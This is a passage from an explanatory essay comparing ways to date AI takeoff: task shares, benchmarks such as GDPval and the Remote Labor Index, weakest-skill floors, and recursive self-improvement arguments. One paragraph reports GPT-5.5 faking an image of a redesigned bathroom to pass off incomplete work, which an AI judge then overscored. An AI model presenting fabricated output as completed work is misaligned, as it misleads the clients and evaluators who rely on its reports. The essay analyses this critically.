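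Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose a model has a total loss of 99 on a file of 100 tokens, an average of 0.99. A second model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 130 tokens averages 0.76. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that started producing breakthroughs in mathematics. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but each company also tests on its own private code. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves, and wants to combine several measures, including general capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

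None of these measurements includes a human score, although Altman and Brockman's limits concern how far AI may exceed people. Adding one would not help much. Hardly any adult could predict the next token of OpenAI's code as well as GPT-3.5, so AI presumably passed the typical adult on this test by 2022, when it was still far worse than that adult at most kinds of work.

A limit on AI development can be set on a scale that has no score for humans. Companies that measured loss in the same way could agree to stop at 0.70, and everyone would know when a model reached it. Anyone can also date a 10-point rise in the ECI and compare it with the next one. Epoch AI has used the index to date an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. But using the index to date human-level AI would require choosing which tests to use to place people on the scale,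 and the choice between GPQA and ARC-AGI-3 alone moves the date by more than a year and a half.

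## Counting the share of human tasks that AI can do

Counting tasks avoids placing people on a scale built for AI. The share rule lists the tasks people do and weights each one, usually by economic value. AI's share is the combined weight of the tasks it could do. Takeoff begins when the share reaches a chosen fraction and ends when it reaches a higher one.

### From 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson worked out the rule in detail in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

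A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could in principle do remotely, or that the worker's brain does. A plumber does cognitive work in looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it, but the muscle power that turns the wrench is not cognitive. AI can "readily" do a task if organizations would profit from adapting their software and working practices to the AI, and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. AI can automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does that work.

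In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by pay in 2020:

weight of task *T* = pay people earned while doing *T* / pay people earned in total

Suppose an economy has two workers who put in the same hours. An accountant earns $60 an hour and splits the time evenly between spreadsheets and clients. A clerk earns $20 an hour and does only spreadsheets. Spreadsheets then account for $50 of every $80 in wages, a weight of 62.5%.

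Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of takeoff. If it were 50%, AI might already be transforming the world by then. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so AI that could do 20% of their work could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's median estimate for this takeoff was about three years. His best guess was that building AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as building it for 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If human investment alone made it grow about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A simulation in which AI also did part of the work of improving AI gave about five years. Davidson then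 ran the simulation many times with different assumptions. The median run took 2.9 years, a tenth of runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5. His personal estimates, which allow for things the model leaves out, also centered on three years but had a wider spread.

Uneven skills are one reason the estimate isn't shorter. Davidson also describes a model in which AI improves along a single dimension and takeoff lasts only six months to two years. He objects that the model ignores the likelihood that AI will pass people at some tasks long before others.

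Two reviews questioned the report's dates. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten thought Davidson's guess that investors would wake up to AI around 2034 was already far too late. Kannegieter, in a review that Davidson encouraged, gave five arguments for longer timelines. Neither view directly implies a shorter or longer takeoff. In the model, takeoff tends to be slower if AGI is harder to build. But for any given difficulty, a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner, because weaker systems have more time to help build it.

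### Uneven skills in a yes-or-no count

The share rule works well when AI skills are uneven. Each task gets a yes or a no, so nobody has to decide how much better level 13 is than level 3, and extra ability at one task can't make up for failure at another. In the invented example, recall rises from level 1.5 in year 1 to level 24 in year 16 but adds the same amount to the share in both years.

Suppose each of the example's four skills stands for a group of tasks. The table gives AI's share when the groups are equally valuable, when the list leaves out dexterity, and when pay is unequal. The made-up pay weights are 10% for recall, 10% for mathematics, 50% for long projects and 30% for dexterity.

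| Year | Newly at human level | Equal weights | Dexterity left out | Unequal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recall | 25% | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | Mathematics | 50% | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | Long projects | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| 16 | Manual dexterity | 100% | | 100% |
| Takeoff, 20% to 100% | | 16 years | 10 years | 10 years |

If the end date is when AI reaches 100%, the weights affect only the start date. AI must be able to do every task on the list, however little the task is worth, so the weakest skill sets the end date. With a threshold slightly below 100%, the weights can affect the end date too. If dexterity were worth 10% of pay and the other three skills 30% each, AI would reach 90% in year 10, six years before it could do everything.

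Human-level performance defines both the start and the end of this takeoff. It ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks people disagree more about how long AI will take to go from hugely useful but below human level to fully human-level. He treats the step from human-level AI to superintelligence separately and guesses that it would take less than a year, mainly because AGI would increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold.

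In the same way, people could count the tasks at which AI is superhuman. In the example, AI is superhuman at a quarter of the tasks from year 2 and at all of them from year 22. It becomes superhuman at some tasks 14 years before it can do all the tasks.

A yes-or-no count also leaves out near misses. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sudden surges of ability on small sets of tasks from steadier gains across many tasks. Even if AI gets only slightly better at thousands of tasks every month, the share may hardly change for a long time and then jump when many tasks that were just below the bar pass it at about the same time.

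### Which tasks go on the list

Almost everyone once worked in farming, and machines have since taken over most of that work. Grace pointed out in 2014 that if human-level AI only had to replace most people in their jobs, farm machinery would have qualified long ago. Davidson's version avoids this problem by basing its count on 2020 pay, since machinery had already replaced most farm workers by then. It also leaves out physical labor, which was much of what the machinery replaced.

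But a fixed list of tasks goes out of date. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. A list from 2020 leaves out such work or gives it the wrong weight. AI could do 100% of the 2020 tasks while people still earned a living from newer ones.

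Redrawing the list of tasks every year would be worse. When a machine takes over a task, employers stop paying people to do it, so the task drops off a list based on pay. Even if AI had replaced half of all paid work, the share of listed tasks it could do would return to near zero each time the list was redrawn.

Grace thought a microscope might pass as human-level. It would pass because, as AI Impacts notes, companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker. This is a good objection to measuring AI by its market value, but a weak one to the share rule. A microscope doesn't take any job off the list, because somebody still has to look through it and decide what they are seeing.

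### Able, affordable and adopted

A claim that AI could do a task may or may not mean that it could do it cheaply. According to AI Impacts, ability at any price matters for whether AI could cause harm or alarm people, while ability at a price similar to a human's matters for jobs and economic growth. Davidson expected the difference between the two to be small. In his 2023 calculation, a suitable chip cost about $1 an hour to rent, and ten of them matched a standard estimate of the brain's computing power, for a total of about $10 an hour. He warned that high demand could push up the price of chips, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

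Neither meaning requires anyone to use the AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and either could be faster. Regulation and caution might delay the use of capable AI for decades, or more advanced systems might be easier to adopt, so that their effects arrive all at once.

Estimates of the current share often blur these distinctions. In 2023, Davidson put the share below 1%, because analysts valued the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year and automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion to world output. Davidson was inferring what AI could do from what people were buying. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answer was that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do.

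By the conference attendees' estimates, AI had already passed Davidson's threshold for the start of takeoff in 2018, but Davidson thought in 2023 that it was still some way off. The attendees also gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of current tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. On that forecast, takeoff would last about half a century, and half of that time would be spent going from 90% to 99%. The attendees counted physical tasks too, which may explain part of the difference.

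### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

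Two earlier surveys asked the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by the dates below.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question asked people to assume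 that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about jobs, or assumed that employers would have to adopt the AI for a job to count as automated.

Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation date as requiring both deployment and capability, although respondents were told to ignore adoption. If careful readers can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too.

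Wording had a large effect even within the task question. Researchers who named a year for each probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The 69-year gap between the task and job forecasts is therefore weak evidence that whole jobs will take seven decades longer to automate than their tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the task and job questions and suggests reporting a range instead, with a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

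The researchers were also poor judges of which tasks AI would learn last, which matters because the date when AI can do every task depends on the last one. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. OpenAI's system solved one in under three years. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

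A newer definition combines tasks and occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for its expert panel as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. AI could meet this definition while failing at up to a tenth of those tasks in each job. The median forecast for when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists was 2050.

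### How much paid work AI completes

Since 2025, researchers have also measured AI's share directly, by giving it work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment buyer. Judges from the profession compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert 47.6% of the time (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). In February 2026, the best score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro (Brand and Burnham, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

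*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of real freelance projects. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes 240 projects from Upwork freelancers, in fields including architecture, video and 3D design. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
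|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | | 15.8% |

If these scores measured Davidson's share, takeoff would have started by September 2025 according to GDPval, but would still not have started in July 2026 according to the Remote Labor Index. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve images, sound or 3D models, which AI handles less well.

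GDPval's percentages are also hard to read as the share of tasks AI can do. If AI were exactly as good as the experts at every task, the judges would prefer its work about half the time. They would also prefer it half the time if it were better at half the tasks and worse at the others. By the share rule, AI can do 100% of the tasks in the first case and 50% in the second.

The Remote Labor Index fits the rule better because it scores each project yes or no. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 has the highest score.

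The headline score counts every project equally, whereas Davidson's rule would weight them by price. The median project cost $200 but the average was over $600, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total cost. An AI that completed 38 projects at $200 each would score 15.8% but earn only about 5% of the total. Scale Labs also tracks the dollars each AI earns, which is closer to Davidson's rule.

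These tests also give some evidence on cost. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, three-quarters of the median freelancer's price. A client who paid $150 for every attempt and could use fewer than one in six of the results would save money by hiring a freelancer.

Even deciding whether AI has done a task takes skill. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

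The newest model doesn't always do best. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula used in chess, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra's lower score doesn't reduce the share of tasks AI can do, because the share rule counts what any available AI could do.

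Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls attempts to predict job automation from complex benchmarks fundamentally flawed. Brand and Burnham are more positive. They expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to track how useful AI is, but they don't think a perfect score would mean that AI could replace whole jobs. The tests give AI complete instructions and one attempt, with no client to question and no company policy to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham also expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking AI's work, which neither test covers.

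## Waiting until the weakest skill reaches human level

The weakest-skill rule dates the start of takeoff to when AI can do the last task on the list, which is when takeoff ends under the share rule. AI becomes human-level when its worst skill is as good as a typical adult's, and superintelligent when its worst skill passes the superhuman line. Grace's 2014 definition follows this rule because it requires a machine to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill. The power mean approaches the same rule as its exponent falls towards minus infinity.

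The rule matches what people usually mean by "general", which is having no large gaps. An employer who hires an office worker assumes the person can read a sign, remember yesterday's meeting and notice when an instruction makes no sense. A system that lacks one of these abilities may fail at a job for which it is otherwise overqualified. The weakest-skill rule reveals such a gap, while an average can hide it, as the AGI Score does with planning.

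The rule also needs less information than an average does. It requires no weights, only the date each skill reaches human level, and it takes the latest of those dates. Like the share rule, it gives no extra credit for skills far above human level. In the invented example, recall could improve ten times as fast without changing either date.

### One bad step in ten

Some work needs every part done well. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Workers make something in a series of steps, and the result depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. In a simple version, quality is the chance that a step goes right, and one mistake ruins the whole job:

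*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *q*ᵢ is the chance of getting step *i* right, *n* is the number of steps and *P* is the chance that the job succeeds. Ten steps at 99% each succeed about 90% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, the job succeeds about 46% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the weak step back to 99% would restore it to about 90%.

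*On Jaggedness* (2026), an online essay, applies the model to AI agents, which have to carry out many tasks in sequence. An agent can do little on its own if its success rate on even one of those tasks is low relative to a person's.

The model supports a heavy penalty for weak skills, but not quite the weakest-skill rule. A job with ten steps at 90% each succeeds only 35% of the time, while a job with nine steps at 99% and one at 50% succeeds 46% of the time, even though its weakest step is much worse. Strong steps can also make up for a weak one. A person who gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time finishes 90% of jobs. An AI that never failed at the first nine steps could match that while getting the tenth right only 90% of the time. When people are already reliable, strong steps can make up for only a little, because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time.

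When people are less reliable, an AI can have a much weaker worst skill and still match them. Someone who gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time finishes 35% of jobs. An AI that gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the other step right 50% of the time finishes 46%. The weakest-skill rule would count this AI as below human level because of that one step, even though it is already better than the person at the whole job.

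### AGI as a floor

The best-known version of the rule is in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rating is the highest level it meets on most of those tasks, even if it does better on some.

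| Rating | Standard | A single-purpose program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
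| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and similar models, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as a general system that reaches the Superhuman level. Takeoff on this scale would run from Competent AGI to superintelligence.

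The comparison group is adults who have the skill. For writing in English, for example, that means only people who are literate and fluent in English. For skills that most people never learn, this sets a higher bar than comparing with the typical adult.

Morris and colleagues soften the rule with the word "most". They hesitate to say what percentage of tasks that means, but think it will be very high and probably not 100%, because individual people also have uneven skills and still count as generally intelligent. Testers can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

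In their 2026 paper introducing the jaggedness index, Morris and colleagues again treat AGI as the floor of a system's general capabilities, with some abilities far above it. They point out that a system could be human-level on average and still have a mix of abilities unlike any person's, so they want to publish a measure of unevenness alongside the floor.

*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay about AI policy, sets a much higher standard. It defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts. According to the chapter, no human can do this, and the ability is comparable to that of a large group of experts combined. Suppose top experts are at level 2 in every skill of the invented example. Dexterity, the slowest skill, reaches level 2 in year 20 and the superhuman line in year 22, so takeoff lasts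 two years. It lasts six years if the standard is the typical adult. A stricter definition of AGI makes takeoff look faster because it dates the start later and leaves the end unchanged.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized *Levels of AGI* for classing every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The criticism fits the invented example in year 8, when the system is ahead of people in two skills and behind in two. It is less narrow than a chess program, but it still can't do most things. Five degrees would describe it better, but they would also give five possible dates for when it became general.

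### The dates in the invented example

Dexterity is the last of the four skills to reach human level, in year 16, and the last to reach the superhuman line, in year 22. By the weakest-skill rule, takeoff therefore lasts six years. If dexterity is left off the list, the weakest skill is long projects, and takeoff runs from year 10 to year 13, starting six years earlier and lasting half as long.

*Levels of AGI* leaves out physical skills, so it would give the earlier dates. Requiring most skills instead of all has the same effect here. If three skills out of four are enough, takeoff again runs from year 10 to year 13, because dexterity is the skill left out. If two are enough, it runs from year 6 to year 8. A rule that requires only most skills is a share rule with a threshold below 100%, and its dates depend on how long the last few tasks take.

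Takeoff can have a negative length if we use different rules to date its start and end, but not if we use the same rule for both, because a skill can't reach level 3 without first passing level 0. The table gives the length of takeoff for each combination of the weakest-skill rule and the plain average.

| | Ends when the average is superhuman (year 8.67) | Ends when the weakest skill is superhuman (year 22) |
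|---|---|---|
| Starts when the average is human-level (year 6) | 2.7 years | 16 years |
| Starts when the weakest skill is human-level (year 16) | −7.3 years | 6 years |

If takeoff starts when the weakest skill reaches human level and ends when the average skill becomes superhuman, superintelligence arrives 7.3 years before human-level AI. The order is reversed because the two dates use different measures. When dexterity, the weakest skill, reaches human level at 0, the average is already 11.25, far above the superhuman threshold of 3.

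People could easily adopt this pair of definitions by accident. Someone might refuse to call AI human-level until a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but be willing to call it superintelligent once its mathematics, science and engineering are far enough ahead of everyone's. Each judgment is reasonable, but together they allow takeoff to end before it begins. Forecasts that take their start and end dates from different surveys can have the same problem.

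The weakest-skill rule is easier to defend for the end of takeoff than for the start, because superintelligence is supposed to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. But the rule must leave out skills with a low ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, or no system would ever count as superintelligent.

### Measuring a floor

Most AI tests measure how hard a problem a system can solve. To apply the weakest-skill rule, researchers need to know what a system fails at, including tasks so easy that no one thought to test them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test for this purpose, which Google DeepMind released on November 24. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

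Kelly and colleagues collected mistakes that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They used these to make a trial set of 500 questions and sorted the skills into 23 types, such as counting objects, following strict formatting instructions and everyday physics. They then wrote new questions, each testing one skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models, tested in May or June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for an advanced AI to get wrong. One question shows a photo of a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word.

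The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In the strictest scoring, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

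The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family when one right answer in four tries was enough. On the strict 16-answer standard, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score. Claude Fable 5.2, which Mollick judged "almost" AGI, scored 73.7%.

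Astra's strict score shows that its mistakes are concentrated in a few weak spots. Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right, and so pass a family, only about 70% of the time, but it passed 92.4% of families. Nearly all of its mistakes fall in about one family in thirteen, where it gets roughly three answers in ten wrong, and it is very reliable on the rest of the exam.

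Those weak spots are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to perception errors, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounting objects for 23%.

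Small error rates matter for long jobs, as in the O-ring model. Rojas notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on each step can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 23 steps, assuming nobody, including the model, catches mistakes.

But the exam does not show that AI is worse than people at easy questions. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the best models beat them by several points. They did so even though the selection favored people, since each original question had to be one that a model got wrong and at least three of the four raters got right. To compare floors fairly, people would also have to give 16 answers per family. A person with a 90.8% success rate who made mistakes at random would pass only about 21% of families. Human mistakes surely cluster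 too, so the real figure would be higher, but there is no reason to expect 100%.

The scores also depend on how much consistency the test demands. A system that sometimes fails will score lower if it has to succeed eight times in a row instead of four. The date therefore depends on the chosen number of repeats, as well as on the list of skills and the human comparison group.

Adding questions to a test can lower a system's worst result but never raise it. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and *Levels of AGI* recommends that testers keep adding tasks. Adding questions is a good way to find weaknesses but an awkward way to date human-level AI, because good testers will keep postponing the date. Imperfect tests postpone it too. If a system has reached human level in all of 20 skills, and each skill's test has an independent 5% chance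 of wrongly failing it, the system has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Known weaknesses get fixed. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7%, from only nine participants. The claim on its website that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out.

### When the last skill doesn't matter

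Even a skill that nobody cares much about can by itself delay the date when AI counts as human-level. *On Jaggedness* imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904, yet still couldn't sell business software as well as the best salesperson. If the standard is the best person at every skill, this AI would not be human-level. Grace makes the same point with a lower standard, using the example of judging poetry.

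A strict standard avoids announcing human-level AI too soon, but it can delay preparation for powerful AI. *On Jaggedness* calls the worst skill a lagging indicator when skills are very uneven. A government that waited for the weakest skill would start preparing in year 16 of the invented example, eight years after the system became superhuman at mathematics.

The 2026 jaggedness paper, by contrast, describes the floor as a leading indicator of dangerous spikes. Morris and colleagues expect these spikes to emerge more often when a system's general abilities are rising, because planning a complex attack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. Both claims can be true, because a rising floor may be a sign of new spikes even though a low floor is poor evidence that none exist already.

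A weak skill can make an AI system more dangerous. *Levels of AGI* warns about AI that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics, and *On Jaggedness* gives the example of a system that explains bioweapons well but judges people's intentions badly. Improving the weak skill would make either system safer. The weakest-skill rule would rate both systems as further from human level because of that skill, which is accurate but could sound reassuring.

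Most people would also fail this test, since by definition half of all adults are below the median in any one skill. If ten skills were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median in all of them. Human skills are somewhat correlated, so the true share is larger, though still a minority. For this reason, Morris and colleagues compare AI with groups of people and call a system smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the group's.

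Another response is to lower the bar to a level that a typical person would pass. With ten independent skills, the typical person's worst one is at about the 7th percentile, so AI could count as human-level when it is above the 7th percentile in all ten. This seems fairer than requiring the median in every skill, and it would make the start of takeoff earlier. The bar would have to be lower for a longer list of skills, because the more skills someone is tested on, the worse their worst one is likely to be.

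### Reaching the result by another route

AI may never need the skill it lacks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves, though Kasparov very probably still had the better feel for a position. A list of the abilities behind good chess, based on watching grandmasters, would have included that intuition, so by the weakest-skill rule Deep Blue would have been below human level on the day it won.

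Go is an even clearer case. Programs that could beat the best professionals had a blind spot that much weaker players could use to win once they knew about it. The programs had reached that level without an ability that someone studying the game beforehand might have called essential.

A dishwasher cleans plates without being able to hold a sponge, so someone dating when machines became good at washing dishes would not wait for one that could hold a sponge. If AI can similarly get around a weakness by being very strong elsewhere, its weakest skill may stay below human level indefinitely without limiting what it achieves. This also weakens the O-ring argument, which assumes a fixed list of steps, because a system that is bad at one step may be able to replace that step with a different one.

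The best reply is to list results instead of abilities. *Levels of AGI* recommends judging what a system can accomplish, however it does so, and choosing tasks that people value in the real world. The list would then include "win at chess" and "wash the dishes", but not "use intuition" or "handle a sponge". A weakness would count only if it led to a worse result. This answers most of the objection, but it brings back a problem with the share rule, which is how to decide which results belong on the list.

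Some abilities will also affect results that nobody thought to list. A Go program's blind spot matters only if the opponent knows about it, but then it decides the game. The weakest-skill rule is better justified where someone is looking for weaknesses to exploit, as in security or war.

### Effects before the floor rises

Morris and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper, much as Grace did in 2014, that AI with very strong skills in some areas could transform society long before its weakest skill reaches human level.

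*On Jaggedness* explains how, using the O-ring model. If someone can split a job into steps at little cost and give each one to whichever of the person and the AI does it better, the job succeeds with probability

*P* = max(*h*₁, *a*₁) × max(*h*₂, *a*₂) × … × max(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

where *h*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the person's and the AI's chances of getting step *i* right. Take the person who gets every step right 90% of the time and the AI with nine steps at 99% and one at 50%. Alone, the person finishes 35% of jobs and the AI 46%. If the person takes over the AI's bad step, together they finish 82%. Most of the possible gain arrives while the AI's weakest skill is far below the person's.

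Some jobs are harder to divide. If each part mixes things AI does well with things it does badly, employers may have no part they can safely hand over to AI. *On Jaggedness* predicts that employers will reorganize work to make it easier to divide, because they have much to gain from doing so as long as AI stays uneven.

Morris and colleagues suggest that how uneven an AI's skills are affects what happens to jobs. Very uneven AI may tend to work alongside people, who would keep the tasks it does badly. AI with more even skills might have little effect until it became cheap enough to compete with people, and then replace them quickly. If so, the date when the weakest skill reaches human level would be a good guide to the effects of AI with even skills, but in that case every rule gives nearly the same date.

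They also expect limited effects while the floor stays at the Emerging level, because a system that is superb at mathematics but has almost no memory or ability to plan would probably change little. This is a sensible reason to pay attention to the floor, but it supports a minimum standard in a few basic abilities, not a requirement of human level in everything. Broad ability also doesn't guarantee large effects. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the economic view that a general technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions.

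### Shortening the list

The usual reply to all these objections is to limit the list to skills that matter. *Levels of AGI* makes physical tasks optional but requires the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* starts from the aspects of human cognition it treats as important enough for an AGI to match. Under either approach, neither tic-tac-toe nor a sales record in business software would delay the date.

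But choosing which skills to include still means choosing weights. Each skill gets a weight of one or zero, and any skill with a weight of one can delay the date on its own. In the invented example, the decision about dexterity changed the date by six years. In late 2026, if the list includes physical work, AI is clearly below human level, because household robots succeed at 12% of real tasks. If the list covers only computer work, the remaining candidates for weakest skill are taste, judgment and some kinds of visual perception, and the evidence doesn't settle whether AI is still behind the typical adult in any of them.

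The weakest-skill rule makes disagreements easy to locate. Two people who reach different dates with an average may differ over weights, units, caps or exponents. If they use the weakest skill and agree on the human standard, they can name the skill each is waiting for and argue about whether it belongs on the list. Whether it does depends on what they want the date for. Someone planning for unemployment has reason to wait for dexterity, but someone worried about cyberattacks does not.

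## Dating takeoff by ability at AI research

The decisive-skill rule dates takeoff by the one ability that its supporters expect to speed up progress in all the others. For most of them, that ability is AI research, because AI that is good at it can help build better AI, which may then improve at everything else. Under this rule, takeoff starts when AI matches people at AI research and ends when it greatly exceeds them.

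The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. Bostrom's crossover depends on the same feedback. But Good's machine is already superhuman at all these activities, and the decisive-skill rule needs an argument that works for a machine with uneven skills.

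### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first sets out Good's argument using a single measure of intelligence, then rebuilds it for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. The new version uses cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities on which people can compare systems.

It needs two of them. *G* is a self-amplifying capacity, which means that a system with more of it is also better at creating systems that have it. *H* is any capacity people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. In Chalmers's example, *G* is programming ability and *H* is some kind of reasoning. The premises are:

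1. People can create a system with more *G* than they have.
2. Any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*.
3. A large enough increase in *G* brings any given level of *H*.

Premise 2 can be written as a formula. Let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* that *x* can build into another system. If system *a* has more *G* than system *b*, then

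*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

If the human level of *G* is 1 and people can build a system at 1.1, that system has 1.1 times as much *G* as its makers. It can therefore build one at 1.21 or higher, which can build one at 1.33 or higher. After 49 generations, *G* is more than 100 times the human level, and by premise 3 a high enough *G* raises *H* too. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, stops the systems from using their abilities.

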